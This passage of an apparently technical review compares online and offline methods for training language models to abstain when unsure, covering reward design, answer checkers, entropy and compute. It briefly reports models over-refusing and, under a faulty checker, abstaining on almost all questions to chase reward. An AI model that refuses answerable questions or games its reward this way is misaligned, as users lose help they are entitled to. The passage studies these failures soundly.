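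Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model abstained on the questions it couldn't answer. They counted a question as beyond the model if none of 64 samples contained the right answer. On GSM8K, 82.6% of the questions on which the model abstained were beyond it by this measure, and it abstained on 71.3% of all such questions. The main text doesn't say which model produced the 64 samples. If it was the trained one, any question on which it always abstains would automatically count as beyond it, and the figures would partly measure how consistently it abstains.

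### Groups with nothing to compare

The model learns nothing from a group of responses that all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If the reward only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, this happens whenever all the answers are wrong, so the model doesn't learn from the hardest questions. Lanchantin and colleagues also skip such questions in DPO, because each pair needs a right and a wrong solution. They report skipping roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch because the solutions were all correct or all wrong.

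A three-way reward provides a learning signal in some of these groups, but only if the model abstains at least once. If it abstains 1% of the time, 15% of groups of 16 will contain an abstention, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2% will. The mistakes that a model repeats every time are therefore the hardest to correct online. If all 16 answers are "Sydney", each earns −1 and the model doesn't change. An offline script can put "I don't know" in the pair no matter how rarely the model generates it.

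Online methods therefore need their own way to get the model to start answering "I don't know". Wei and colleagues prompt the model to give that answer if it is uncertain. Huang and colleagues first use a short round of SFT to teach the response format, then run GRPO with a prompt that offers "I don't know" as an option. They later remove that option from the prompt but keep the reward.

Long online training may also make the answers less varied. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on mathematics problems. It fell sharply in the online and semi-online runs, and attempts to keep it steady did not reliably work. Offline DPO showed no drop, but its entropy was measured on old responses, where a drop could not have appeared. As entropy falls, all 16 answers in a group are more likely to be the same, which leaves fewer groups with anything to compare.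 Agreement between samples also becomes a less reliable sign that the model knows the answer. Entropy fell less in the chat experiments, and none of the runs involved abstention, so the effect on honesty training is uncertain.

### How much depends on the reward

Wei and colleagues trained three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining and tested them on CRAG. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct, $p$, is above $(1+a)/2$. The last three columns show the same models' scores when each abstention receives a credit of −0.5, 0 or 0.5. Most of these scores can be calculated from the published shares.

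| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Credit −0.5 | Credit 0 | Credit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance and that a positive reward encourages too much abstention. But their score gives abstentions no credit, which matches the training reward of 0. If each abstention is worth 0.5, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores highest. The negative reward does worse than 0 even when the score penalises abstentions. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1 points.

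The program that checks the answers has an even larger effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that judged answers with a simple rule-based check, the score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to −3.6, with 3.6% of answers wrong, so the model gave practically no correct answers and abstained on about 96% of the questions. A check that rejects correct answers lowers the model's apparent accuracy. If the model is right 80% of the time and the check rejects half of its correct answers, the apparent accuracy is 40%, and the reward favours abstention. The same errors would create false "unknown" labels offline, but a designer can inspect stored labels before training.

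Adding a reward for reasoning quality did not improve results. Wei and colleagues used a second judge to score the reasoning and tried three methods of combining that score with the three-way reward. The methods reached 37.0, 36.1 and 35.6 on CRAG, all slightly below the 37.2 from the three-way reward alone.

A learned reward model makes its own errors, which limit how honest PPO can make the language model. Xue and colleagues' reward model judged answers correctly 82% of the time on TriviaQA but only 67% on NQ-Open when trained without uncertainty estimates. Training it with both estimates raised those figures to 87% and 72%.

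### What each approach requires

| | Stored pairs | Pairs resampled at intervals | Group rewards at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the responses | up to the whole training run | up to the chosen interval | current |
| Reference answers | needed to label the questions | needed again for each new set of pairs | needed at every step |
| An abstention the model never gives | the script can add it | the script can add it | the model has to produce it first |
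| Problems seen in training | over-refusal; chosen responses losing probability | a sharp drop after too many rounds | falling entropy; collapse if the checker is poor |
| What the model learns to output | an answer, a hedge or an abstention | the same | an answer or an abstention, or a confidence figure |

Compute depends more on the length of the responses than on their number. Xue and colleagues took 18 minutes to draw one short answer to each of 10,000 questions from Llama-3-8B on four A100 GPUs, and only 25 minutes to draw ten. At that rate, drawing ten samples for each of Cheng and colleagues' 78,900 training questions would take about three and a quarter hours. REIN draws only 16 responses per question, but each contains written reasoning and can run to 2,048 tokens, and the model has to generate new ones every time it returns to the question.

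Online training also makes generation and training wait for each other, because each new batch of responses has to come from the updated weights. If the responses are resampled only every 100 updates, other processors can generate all the responses for that interval in parallel. DPO trains on two responses per question, while GRPO trains on the whole group and needs more memory. Given Lanchantin and colleagues' results, resampling at intervals is the obvious first upgrade for a designer who already has a script for building honesty pairs, although they haven't shown that it works for abstention.

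Nearly every method here, online or offline, requires reference answers during training. The exception is the chat half of Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, where the reward model scored long responses higher and the answers grew longer as training went on. Rewarding agreement between answers instead of correctness would remove the need for reference answers, but it would also reward repeated mistakes.

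Online training can also use outdated labels. UALIGN samples new responses throughout, but its reward model and both uncertainty estimates come from the original model and never change. Xue and colleagues defend this on the grounds that training hardly altered how often the Llama model answered correctly. Their counts show a modest shift, with the number of TriviaQA questions whose sampled accuracy was below 0.5 falling from 4,190 to 3,744 out of 9,960. At least 446 questions (4.5%) crossed that threshold, and probably more, since any that fell below it would offset others that rose above it.

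Training can be unstable with both approaches. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training diverge suddenly. They reduced these failures by changing a setting of the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, so that it makes smaller changes when the gradient is close to zero. On chat requests, an interval of 100 updates was too unstable to use. On mathematics problems, online DPO with a fixed reference model tended to produce shorter and shorter responses until its performance dropped.
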